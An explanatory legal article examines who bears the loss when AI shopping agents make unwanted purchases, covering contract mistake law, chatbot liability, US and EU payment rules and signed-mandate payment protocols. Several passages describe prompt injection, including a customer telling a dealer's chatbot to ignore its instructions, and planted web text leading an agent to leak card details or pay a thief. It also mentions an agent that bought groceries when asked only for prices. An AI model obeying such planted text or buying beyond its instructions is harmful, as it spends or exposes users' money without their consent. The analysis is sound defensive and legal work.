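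Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid an erroneous order if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. A shop and the maker of a shopping agent could agree that the shop will repeat each order back and the agent will compare it with the user's request. The buyer could then refuse ten cases ordered by mistake if the shop had skipped its step, but not if her agent had skipped the comparison. Consumers seldom have such an agreement with a shop, though a shopping platform could write one into its rules.

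Everything else falls under the general law of mistake. In the drafters' summary of American contract law, a mistaken party can get out of a contract if she does not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know about it. An order for ten grand pianos to be delivered to a flat might give a shop reason to suspect a mistake, but an order for ten phone cases would not, since people buy them as gifts.

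### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

When a shop's own software takes an order, it is not obvious what the shop has reason to know. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program lost access to outside prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had software that calculated its own prices from the orders on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.

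Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 gave up 309 units of ether, worth about 12 bitcoins, and received 3,092 bitcoins from two other customers of the exchange. Neither customer had chosen the price. They had borrowed to trade, and the exchange was designed to close such customers' positions automatically at the best available price if it calculated that they might not be able to repay. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

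The majority held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades, because its terms described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine also argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had been mistaken and B2C2 had taken advantage. In Singapore, that argument requires proof that B2C2 actually knew of the mistake, or that it ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

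The judges decided to look at the programmer's state of mind when a program always gives the same output for the same input. They asked whether Boonen wrote the software knowing, or when he should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept its offer, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. The majority found no such knowledge. It also counted anything learned between the programming and the contract, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot claim not to have known about it.

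The second part of this test is easy to apply to shops. If a shop's manager learns on Monday that a badly designed page makes agents order ten items instead of one, and she leaves the page unchanged because sales are up, her knowledge would count for Tuesday's orders. The first part is hard to apply to a language-model agent, which can respond differently to the same request. Its developer knows nothing about the particular phone case, and its user wrote only one sentence. The Singapore Court of Appeal tied its reasoning to predictable programs, so it did not settle whose state of mind a court should examine when the program is unpredictable.

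The majority relied partly on English law. In a 2007 case, the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software issued for them, even when they were unaware of a particular policy. The exception for mistakes can be narrow. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a claim over a delayed ship after its employee used the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the date was a fact the deal was based on, not one of its terms.

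On that reasoning, an English buyer whose agent orders ten cases instead of one has at least made a mistake about a term, the quantity. If her agent books a hotel for Tuesday night because it has the wrong date for the meeting, that mistake is not about a term, and the booking would stand even if the hotel had guessed the mistake.

### The United Nations' rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that do not always behave predictably. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. In the text and official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) separates the question of whose act an automated action is from the question of its legal consequences.

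Under article 7, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The guide lists relevant factors, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot disown the action solely because the result was unexpected. Other law governs any claim she has against the company that supplied the agent.

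Article 8 softens this, but countries can leave it out. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. According to the guide, the article can apply to faulty programming and to interference by outsiders, so it might help the victim of a prompt injection.

Article 8 would rarely help the user with the ten phone cases. The shop had no reason to know that the number was wrong, and that alone is enough for her to lose. She might also fail the other condition, because what she could have expected depends partly on the information she received about the agent. Developers warn users that agents make mistakes, and the more often they do, the harder it is for a user to argue that a mistake was unforeseeable. The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, and a shop might do that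 in its standard terms.

Europe has less material for consumers. The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Its separate model terms for contracts between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), were still an unapproved draft in May 2026. Neither document is EU legislation.

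### What a company's chatbot promises

A company that puts a chatbot on its website may have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no applications after travel.

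Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within days, but Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a 200-dollar coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

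Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to somebody who reasonably relies on it. News of the case can give the impression that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheap ticket, but the decision did not rest on one. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that this caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five points. He saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another.

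He set the damages at 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, and added interest and fees for a total of 812.02. The two tickets listed in the decision come to 1,640.36 dollars, not the 1,630.36 he used, so an addition error seems to have cost Moffatt ten dollars.

A contract claim might have produced a similar sum, but if the reduction had been a term of the ticket, Air Canada would have owed it however careful it had been. Misrepresentation requires both carelessness and reliance, so a traveller who would have bought the same ticket at full price anyway could not show that the chatbot's answer had cost her anything. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a suitable clause would have protected it.

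In OpenAI's example, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell her a car for one dollar. Unlike Moffatt, she could not reasonably rely on the chatbot's answer. Even if it says yes, she can hardly claim she believed the dealer had agreed, because she had just told the chatbot to disregard the dealer's wishes. In most American states, the dealer could argue that she had reason to know of the mistake. In Singapore, a court would treat the contract as void if it found that she actually knew of the mistake.

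UNCITRAL's article 8 gives the dealer less protection. The customer clearly knew that the dealer did not expect the sale, but the dealer must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the sale. That may be hard, because anyone who deploys a chatbot today could have read about people tricking chatbots. The dealer would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which article 8 leaves in place.

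Many bargains with chatbots lie between these two cases. Claudius set the prices in Anthropic's office shop, so a customer who talked it into a 25% discount could reasonably believe that the discount was real. Giving way to a persistent customer is poor business, but human shopkeepers do it too, and the law doesn't usually release them from the deal. The journalists who used forged board minutes to take over the newsroom's vending machine could not claim that they reasonably believed their deals were real.

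### Who gains from a confirmation step?

A confirmation can affect the outcome differently depending on who gives it and where the dispute takes place. Some of the effects below are inferences, because the rules do not mention AI agents that ask their users for approval.

| Confirmation | Jurisdiction | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| The shop shows the order before accepting it | US states with UETA | Helps the shop: an individual loses the special right to undo her own error |
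| Both sides agree to check each order, and one fails to | US states with UETA | Helps the side that did check |
| The user approves the order in her own agent | US states with UETA | Helps the shop prove that the order was hers |
| The buyer has agreed with the seller that she may review each deal | Singapore | Helps the buyer, who can still refuse |
| The user approves an unusual action | Countries that enact UNCITRAL's article 8 | Helps the other party: she can hardly call the action unexpected |
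| The chatbot links to the correct policy | British Columbia | Did not help Air Canada |

The Singapore entry comes from a remark in *Quoine*. The majority noted that the traders had chosen not to bargain for a right to review or confirm their deals, and refused to give them "another last look" afterwards. A seller hasn't agreed to wait for an approval prompt inside a consumer's own agent, so the prompt doesn't give the consumer such a right against the seller. If the agent skips the prompt and orders, the seller can treat the order as final.

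Having staff approve a chatbot's answers is more useful to a company than having the chatbot link to the policy. If an Air Canada employee had checked what the chatbot was telling customers about refunds, they might have found the error, and the airline would have had some evidence of reasonable care.

For the user, a prompt can prevent a bad purchase and also make it harder to undo one that she fails to notice. Let e be the share of unwanted purchases that she could have escaped afterwards if she had never approved them, and assume that approval ends every chance of escape. Without a prompt, her expected loss is p × (1 − e) × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is better for her when

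p × (d − e) × L > c.

In the example of the 400-dollar flight, the chance of error is 5% and the interruption costs 50 cents. If the user could have escaped one in five unwanted purchases that she had not approved, the prompt is worth having only if she catches more than 22.5% of the errors. It would benefit the participants in Microsoft's experiment, who caught about 54%, but the testers in Anthropic's study, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would do better without it.

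The assumption is harsh, because approval rarely removes every defence. A shop that lied about the flight could not use her click as a defence, and rights to a refund may not depend on contract law at all. If the approval prompt read "Complete the order?" and left out the quantity, she never really approved ten phone cases. That gives her a complaint against the agent's developer, but the shop, which never saw the prompt, can still point to an order from her account.

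## Who bears the loss from an unwanted payment?

A user whose agent orders ten phone cases could, in principle, owe the shop for all ten and still have a claim against her bank. Contract law determines whether she owes the price. Payment law determines whether anyone had authority to charge her card or account, and who pays if nobody did. The answers differ when a thief buys groceries with her card, because the purchase is real but he had no authority to use the card. They also differ when she pays a fake shop herself, since she made the payment but bought nothing.

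As of November 2026, no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK dealt specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes. Banks and courts have to apply older rules, which lawmakers wrote with stolen and borrowed cards in mind.

### American debit cards

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the detailed rules under it, cover debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's account. BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a copy of the regulation, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

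If a transfer meets all three, the consumer's loss is capped at 50 dollars, capped at 500 dollars or unlimited, depending on how promptly she reports the problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, says carelessness does not raise these limits, so someone who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection. A bank can't charge her for an unauthorised transfer unless it has told her about her liability and whom to notify, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

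However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the card, or another means of access to her account, to the person who made it. She remains liable for that person's transfers until she notifies the bank that they are no longer authorised. A consumer who lends her card can therefore be liable for more than one who loses it with the PIN written on it.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, applies this exclusion to AI agents. If a user gives an agent her credentials, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even when the agent goes beyond what she intended. This presumption doesn't apply if she had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, or if the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin calls the law between user and bank largely settled. If Geoffrey Fowler had saved a debit card in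 his grocery account, his bank would probably have owed him nothing for the eggs Operator bought, even though he had asked it only about prices.

The exclusion is harder to apply to a product such as ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the card number from the agent. A user could argue that she never gave the agent her card. But the term "access device" in the CFPB's text of the regulation covers a "card, code, or other means of access", and a wallet that lets an agent pay looks like one. Hiding the number makes it harder to steal but probably doesn't make the bank bear the loss.

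Suppose a user gives an agent standing permission to buy household goods whenever they run low, then turns that permission off in the agent's settings. If a fault lets the agent place one more order, she may still bear the loss, because she never told the bank. Regulation E has a category for transfers that a consumer authorises in advance, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limits it to payments that recur at substantially regular intervals. That includes a monthly gym fee but not the payments an agent makes when it finds washing powder at a good price.

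### American credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z govern credit cards. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014), a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. According to America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*, the cardholder then owes at most 50 dollars, or the value of what the other person obtained if that is lower. These rules also cover business cards, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*. A firm whose agent pays by company credit card can therefore rely on them, whereas Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts.

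Regulation Z's definition has no exclusion for a card that its owner handed over, so a dispute is more likely to depend on whether the agent had authority to buy. A user who asked only for prices gave no actual authority, but she may have given apparent authority. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a reprint of Goodwin's analysis, says this broad standard "arguably" covers an agent that oversteps. That caution is sensible because logging an agent in to compare prices is weaker evidence of permission than telling it to do the shopping, although the shop sees the same account and saved card in both cases.

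The requirement that the cardholder receive no benefit could defeat some claims by itself. Fowler's eggs arrived, and someone in his position who ate them would struggle to argue that he gained nothing from the payment. A user who wants her money back should therefore leave the goods unused and offer to return them.

Under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the agent ordered the wrong coffee machine and the shop sent that machine, the shop delivered as agreed. She would have a better chance of disputing the charge if she refused the machine at the door. If a dishonest seller sends nothing, she can dispute the charge without having to prove that the agent lacked authority.

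The card networks also promise "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, and many banks are more generous than the law requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But the network or bank still decides whether an agent's purchase was unauthorised. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that private network rules will determine how companies classify and dispute agents' payments long before courts settle the law. That seems likely for small sums, since few people would sue over 300 dollars. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep a signed record of consent for every order from an agent, which would help them oppose a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment after a dispute).

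### Is software a "person"?

Both regulations refer to a payment by a "person" other than the consumer or cardholder. Regulation E's definition, as Lexaris reproduces it, covers natural persons and organisations. A program is neither, so when an agent carries out a payment, someone has to decide who made it.

The user may have made the payment herself, with the program as her tool. In that case no other person was involved, so the payment was not unauthorised under either regulation. The developer might instead count as the person who made the payment, since it is a company and runs the agent. For a debit card, the user would probably still bear the loss, because she gave the developer's product access to her account. For a credit card, she could at least argue that the developer had no authority to make that purchase. If no person made the payment, it falls outside both regulations' definitions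 of an unauthorised payment, and she again has no claim on that basis.

The choice makes little difference when an agent oversteps with a debit card, because the user probably bears the loss in every case. With a credit card, the choice could determine whether she pays 50 dollars or 300.

Chargeflow reports that regulators have not applied the authority test to AI agents. The closest court ruling concerned a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems under that law.

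If judges applied the same reasoning to payment cards, a cardholder would lose even the argument that the agent lacked authority to pay. But the ruling fits a purchase the user requested much better than one she never mentioned, because a user who directs an agent to look at a shop has not necessarily directed it to spend money there.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, is less confident than Goodwin. After meeting with banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates, it said the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agents' payments, but it did not call for immediate new regulation. The disagreement is partly about scope. Goodwin's answer is convincing when a user knowingly gives an agent her debit card, but less convincing when the agent uses a saved card she had forgotten about or when an attacker has misled the agent.

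### When an attacker misleads the agent

Someone who loses her card details through fraud has better protection than someone who simply shares them. The CFPB says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing account information has not furnished an access device, so the fraudster's later transfers are unauthorised. The official interpretation of Regulation E contradicts an argument, described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), that even a tricked consumer has "furnished" access because she handed it over.

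Suppose planted text on a web page makes an agent reveal the user's debit card number, and a thief then uses it to spend 300 dollars. The thief is a person, he had no authority, and the user got no benefit. The only new element is that he tricked her software instead of her, and it would be odd to protect a user who is tricked herself but not one whose agent is tricked.

The same page might instead make the agent send the 300 dollars directly to the thief. The payment then comes from the user's own agent, using access she deliberately gave it. The CFPB's answer concerns transfers by someone who obtained account information through fraud, so it doesn't clearly help her. She could argue that the thief really started the transfer and used the agent to carry it out. The bank would reply that the agent was still acting for her when it sent the money.

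### What European banks must ask

In the EU, banks generally have to use strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer proves who she is with two independent elements, such as her phone and a fingerprint. Chambers' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* explains that the authentication code this generates must be specific to the amount and the payee. If a user approves a payment of 300 euros to one shop, the code can't authorise 310 euros or a payment to another shop.

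A confirmation step controlled by the bank is harder to bypass than one that depends on the model. A hostile web page may cause an agent to skip its own confirmation step, but it can't supply the user's fingerprint. However, the bank's check shows the user only the amount and payee. If the agent orders ten phone cases instead of one, the larger total may alert her. But if it books the right hotel for the wrong night at the usual price, both details match what she expected, so the check won't reveal the mistake.

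The requirement also makes it hard to give an agent standing permission to pay. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement with the customer, such as subscription charges, can be exempt from fresh authentication. These are called merchant-initiated transactions, or MITs. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the EU's new payment rules would not let agents use this exemption, because the merchant does not initiate the payment when an agent buys something at the customer's request. A standing arrangement with the merchant itself would still qualify, so a user could let one grocer charge her every week. She could not use the exemption to let an agent buy from whichever grocer was cheapest.

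Osborne Clarke, an international law firm, considers payments by AI agents permissible in the EU. In its view, the open problem is how a user can delegate authority to an agent while meeting the rules on consent, authentication and liability.

The new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the main refund rules would apply from late 2028 or early 2029. Banks would have to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day unless they had objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence.

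The regulation would also give consumers a refund when a fraudster posing as their own bank manipulates them into paying. The right doesn't cover investment or romance scams, and it wouldn't cover a fake shop that misleads an agent, because the shop isn't posing as the bank. Under the Council text, a payment provider that refuses this refund must prove that the consumer was grossly negligent, as Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains. A bank might well argue that letting an agent use a saved card unsupervised was grossly negligent.

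### Cancelling within 14 days

For most mistakes with an honest shop, a European consumer has a simpler remedy than a claim against her bank. She can cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, as the European consumer organisation BEUC notes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). She can therefore send back all ten phone cases even if she approved the order, whether the error was caused by her, her agent or a confusing web page.

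The right has exceptions, including hotel rooms for fixed dates, so it would not help the traveller whose agent booked the wrong night. Where it does apply, it helps only if the buyer notices the purchase in time and the seller is real.

### Europe's proposed rules for shopping agents

On 11 November 2026, the EU's executive published a proposal for a law on unfair treatment of consumers, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 26 would apply to businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. As William Fry explains, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings when she first uses the agent:

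- approve every contract;
- approve only some contracts, for example those above a price she sets;
- approve none, so that the agent buys on its own.

She could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asked her, it would have to show basic information such as the price and the seller's identity. The provider would also have to send her a lasting record of her choice, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Lawyers at Bristows, whom CIOtrends cites, think the definition could cover simple shopping programs with fixed rules as well as AI.

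Even under the third setting, if the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to approve the purchase. For example, an agent whose provider earned a 15-euro commission on a 300-euro coffee machine would have to ask. Bristows considers it unclear whether a commission that the seller pays only after the sale would count. William Fry notes that a shop's own assistant always has an interest in selling the shop's goods, so it might never be able to buy from that shop without asking.

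The proposal would not settle who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. It leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so courts in 27 countries could reach different answers. According to William Fry, the proposal's ban on manipulative web pages also does not mention sellers that manipulate the agent instead of the consumer. The proposal does state that consumers keep their rights when they use an agent, even a fully autonomous one, so a user who chose never to approve purchases could still return the coffee machine.

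The third setting could also conflict with bank authentication. A consumer may tell her agent never to ask her, but her bank may still require a code from her phone for that amount and payee. Financial services fall outside Article 26, so the proposal does not remove this conflict.

Parliament and the Council can still change the text, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

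### British guidance on agents

In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer protection regulator, told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. This applies even when another company designed or supplied the agent (Taylor Wessing, 2026). For example, a shop can't blame its software supplier if its chatbot refuses a refund that the law requires.

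According to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the guidance is not legally binding and addresses businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It therefore gives little help to a customer whose own agent buys the wrong thing.

Another British scheme that might offer a model requires payment firms to reimburse victims of certain bank-transfer scams up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The law firm Freshfields (2026) considers what would happen if regulators extended this approach to agents. On a £300 loss, each firm would pay £150 and the agent's developer would pay nothing, though Freshfields suggests that payment firms negotiate contracts with developers to share the risk.

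### One wrong order under four sets of facts

The table below shows who would probably bear the loss if an agent spent 300 dollars (300 euros in the EU column) on a coffee machine that the user doesn't want. In the first three cases, the seller is honest, and the American shop refuses returns. In the fourth, a planted instruction makes the agent send the money to a thief, and no machine arrives.

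| What the user did | US debit card | US credit card | EU | How sure is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved this machine at this price | User | User | Shop, if she cancels within 14 days | Fairly sure |
| Told the agent to buy a suitable machine | User | Probably the user | Shop, if she cancels within 14 days | Fairly sure |
| Asked only for a comparison of prices | Probably the user | User or bank, depending on authority | Shop, if she cancels within 14 days | Unsure for credit cards |
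| Asked for a machine, but a web page misled the agent | Probably the user if the agent paid; mostly the bank if a thief used stolen card details | Probably not the user, because she can dispute goods that never came | Probably the user if she authenticated the payment | Unsure, except for stolen card details |

In the second case, the agent may have bought a machine that takes ground coffee when the user had capsules. She had authorised it to spend money on a coffee machine, and a poor choice doesn't cancel that authorisation. Payment law barely covers her complaint, which is about the agent's competence.

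The third case is Fowler's, at ten times the price. Let a be the chance that a bank or court accepts that a credit card purchase was unauthorised. The user's expected loss is at most

a × 50 + (1 − a) × 300.

If the user has an even chance of winning, her expected loss is 175 dollars, compared with probably 300 on a debit card. This case should arise less often in the EU, because the bank would normally ask her to authenticate the payment. She would then discover that an agent she had asked to compare prices was trying to buy.

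The fourth case is the only one in which the right to cancel is useless, because the thief won't return the money. The payment method also matters most in this case. An American with a credit card can complain that nothing arrived. With a debit card, she may have to prove exactly how the attack worked, which she probably can't do without the developer's logs.

### What the developer owes

If neither the bank nor the shop owes the user anything, she could still try to recover the loss from the company that made the agent. Goodwin sees disputes between users and the platforms that make payments on their behalf as the greater legal risk, because the legal position between user and bank is clearer.

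Anthropic states that users remain responsible for Claude's purchases. As a matter of contract, this can affect only a claim against Anthropic. It can't remove a cardholder's statutory rights against her bank, although the bank might use it as evidence that she had accepted the agent's actions as her own.

OpenAI's admission to Fowler that Operator had made a mistake could support a claim that the product did not work as promised, but hardly anyone would bring such a claim over 31 dollars. If a developer's agents made a million such purchases, they would cause 31 million dollars in losses, but each user would still have only a small claim.

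Article 36 of Europe's proposed law would let a trader that is liable for an unfair online practice seek compensation for some of these losses from business partners whose conduct contributed to the practice. William Fry expects this to affect contracts between the companies that sell agents and the companies that supply their models. A consumer whose agent made an unwanted purchase would still depend on national law.

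### Does the law explain why agents ask?

American payment law doesn't explain well why agents ask before paying. No rule described here requires them to ask, and a debit card user tends to bear the loss whether the agent asks or not. Yet OpenAI requires approval for every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, which it offers only in the United States. OpenAI's stated reasons for Operator's confirmations were harm and reversibility, and the confirmations also covered emails, which payment law doesn't cover.

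Companies may still have a legal motive, which they don't advertise, for asking users to approve purchases. In the third case, the credit card user had a chance of paying only 50 dollars. If she had approved the purchase, that chance would have almost disappeared, and the shop and the developer would have had a record to use against her. A company that wanted only such a record would need little more than a button and a timestamp. A prompt that shows the total, the cancellation terms and the agent's assumptions costs more to build, but it gives the user a real opportunity to say no.

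In the EU, the law does explain one confirmation, the bank's check of the amount and payee, but that rule is older than today's shopping agents and leaves out most of what an agent can get wrong. The right to cancel makes the agent's own question less valuable. Suppose a user can return nine in ten wrong orders at no cost, whether or not she approved them. With a 5% chance of error and a user who catches four errors in five, asking before a 300-euro order saves

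0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 300 = 1.20 euros,

compared with 12 euros if she could return nothing. That still justifies an interruption worth 50 cents. If she caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the saving would be about 20 cents, and she would do better to let the agent order and check the parcel when it arrived.

If the Digital Fairness Act passes in its current form, developers will have a legal reason to offer confirmations to European consumers. Consumers will decide how many they get, except where the provider has a conflict of interest.

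## Can limits set in advance replace approval of each purchase?

A user could approve a set of limits once instead of approving every order. In June 2026 Jack Forestell, chief product and strategy officer of the card network Visa, gave the example of a customer who tells ChatGPT to find wireless headphones for under $150. The agent would choose a pair and pay for it, as Ortutay and Sweet reported in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026). The customer might also set a deadline and name the shops she trusts.

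OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to stay within an agreed budget, but a model can forget or misread the budget. Several payment schemes therefore also give the limit to the shop or the card company, so ordinary software can refuse any payment that breaks it.

### How a signed mandate works

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It later donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and published version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

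AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has allowed. If anyone changes a mandate after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the card receive a payment mandate covering the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "trusted surface" to show the user what she is signing. The trusted surface is a program with no language model in it, such as a screen in a banking app, so a misled agent cannot change what it displays.

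When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the goods and the price.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and this signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the mandate and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
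4. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the basket and requests payment.
5. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The shop and the processor then send back signed receipts.

The user can also sign in advance and leave. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a particular pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below 100 dollars:

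1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants and drafts the limits. She approves them on the trusted surface, which creates "open" mandates that only this agent can use.
2. The agent shops alone. When it finds a basket that fits, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own digital key.
3. The shop receives the open and closed checkout mandates and checks the limits on products and sellers. The company that holds her card details receives the open and closed payment mandates and checks the limits on the payment, including the price. If either company's software does not recognise a limit, it must treat the limit as broken.
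4. A shop that can't tell whether the basket fits may insist that the user come back and approve it herself.

The limits can specify the permitted shops, products, quantities, cards and dates, and the lowest and highest price. They can also set how often the agent may pay and how much it may spend in total.

The user still has to read the limits carefully, because the agent drafts them. If the agent mishears "under 150" as "under 950" and the user signs without noticing, every later check will enforce the wrong figure.

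### A token for one shop and one basket

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. To buy something, the agent opens a checkout session with a seller, adds the items and the buyer's details, and picks a delivery option. The seller's payment processor then turns the user's card details into a token. The sample token in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* can be used only once, for at most 100 dollars, with one seller, in one checkout session and before a set expiry time. The payment processor Adyen applies the same restrictions in its version.

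An agent can't use this token to wait for a price drop or choose among five shops, because the token belongs to a checkout that is already under way. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as unusable outside the limits of the purchase the user approved. It therefore protects the user's approval rather than replacing it. If she approves headphones for 149 dollars at one shop, nobody can use the token to charge her 900 dollars at another.

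OpenAI first used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. It launched on 29 September 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025). Stripe promised sellers that they could reach AI agents through a single integration and keep control of what they sold. But OpenAI charged sellers 4% of each sale, or almost $6 on a $149 pair of headphones. Ortutay and Sweet report that sellers found the fee too high, that few joined and that the process was error-prone. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026, though Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* says only that OpenAI scaled it back. None of these reports lists weak spending limits as a cause, and the token itself may have been safe.

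### Visa and Mastercard

A card network has a large advantage because shops already accept its cards. On 10 June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's agents would be able to pay, in principle, at the more than 175 million places that accept Visa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Visa would issue tokens that each worked for only one agent. The user would set a spending cap, restrict which sellers the agent could buy from and choose which purchases needed their approval. Visa would monitor for fraud and handle refunds and chargebacks.

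In June this was still a plan. The companies gave no launch date or price, and they did not yet know what users would see. Visa warned on its product page that the final version might lack some of the features described there.

Axios also mentions coding agents that could buy computing power within a user's limits. A spending cap probably suits computing power better than it suits headphones, because server hours are mostly interchangeable and the main danger is buying too many.

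Mastercard has a rival scheme called Agent Pay. It has also announced agents that buy services for businesses, such as advertising for a coffee shop. According to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), an unofficial guide, Mastercard and Visa chair a FIDO Alliance group that is writing common standards based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework.

Forestell expects people to approve most purchases themselves at first. He suggests that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask whether it should stop checking. But a thousand approvals would not prove that the user had read the prompts, and neither do the high approval rates in Claude Code.

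### Headphones under 150 dollars

Suppose the user allows one order of up to 150 dollars, placed by Friday. The table compares that limit with a stricter one that also lists the acceptable models, the quantity and the shops.

| What the agent orders | Price and date only | Models, quantity and shops as well |
|---|---|---|
| A 900-dollar pair | Blocked | Blocked |
| A suitable pair on Saturday | Blocked | Blocked |
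| Two pairs at 70 dollars each, in one order | Passes | Blocked |
| The wrong model at 149 dollars | Passes | Blocked, unless the agent put it on the list |
| The right model from a shop that ignores complaints | Passes | Blocked, unless the shop is on the list |
| The right model with a free music trial that renews | Passes | Blocked if the trial is a separate item in the basket; passes if it appears only in the terms |

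The music service could not use a single-use token to collect its later fees. The user might still owe them, because the token limits what a company can charge to her card but doesn't change what she agreed to. If she had signed a mandate for repeated payments, the renewals could go through until they used up her budget.

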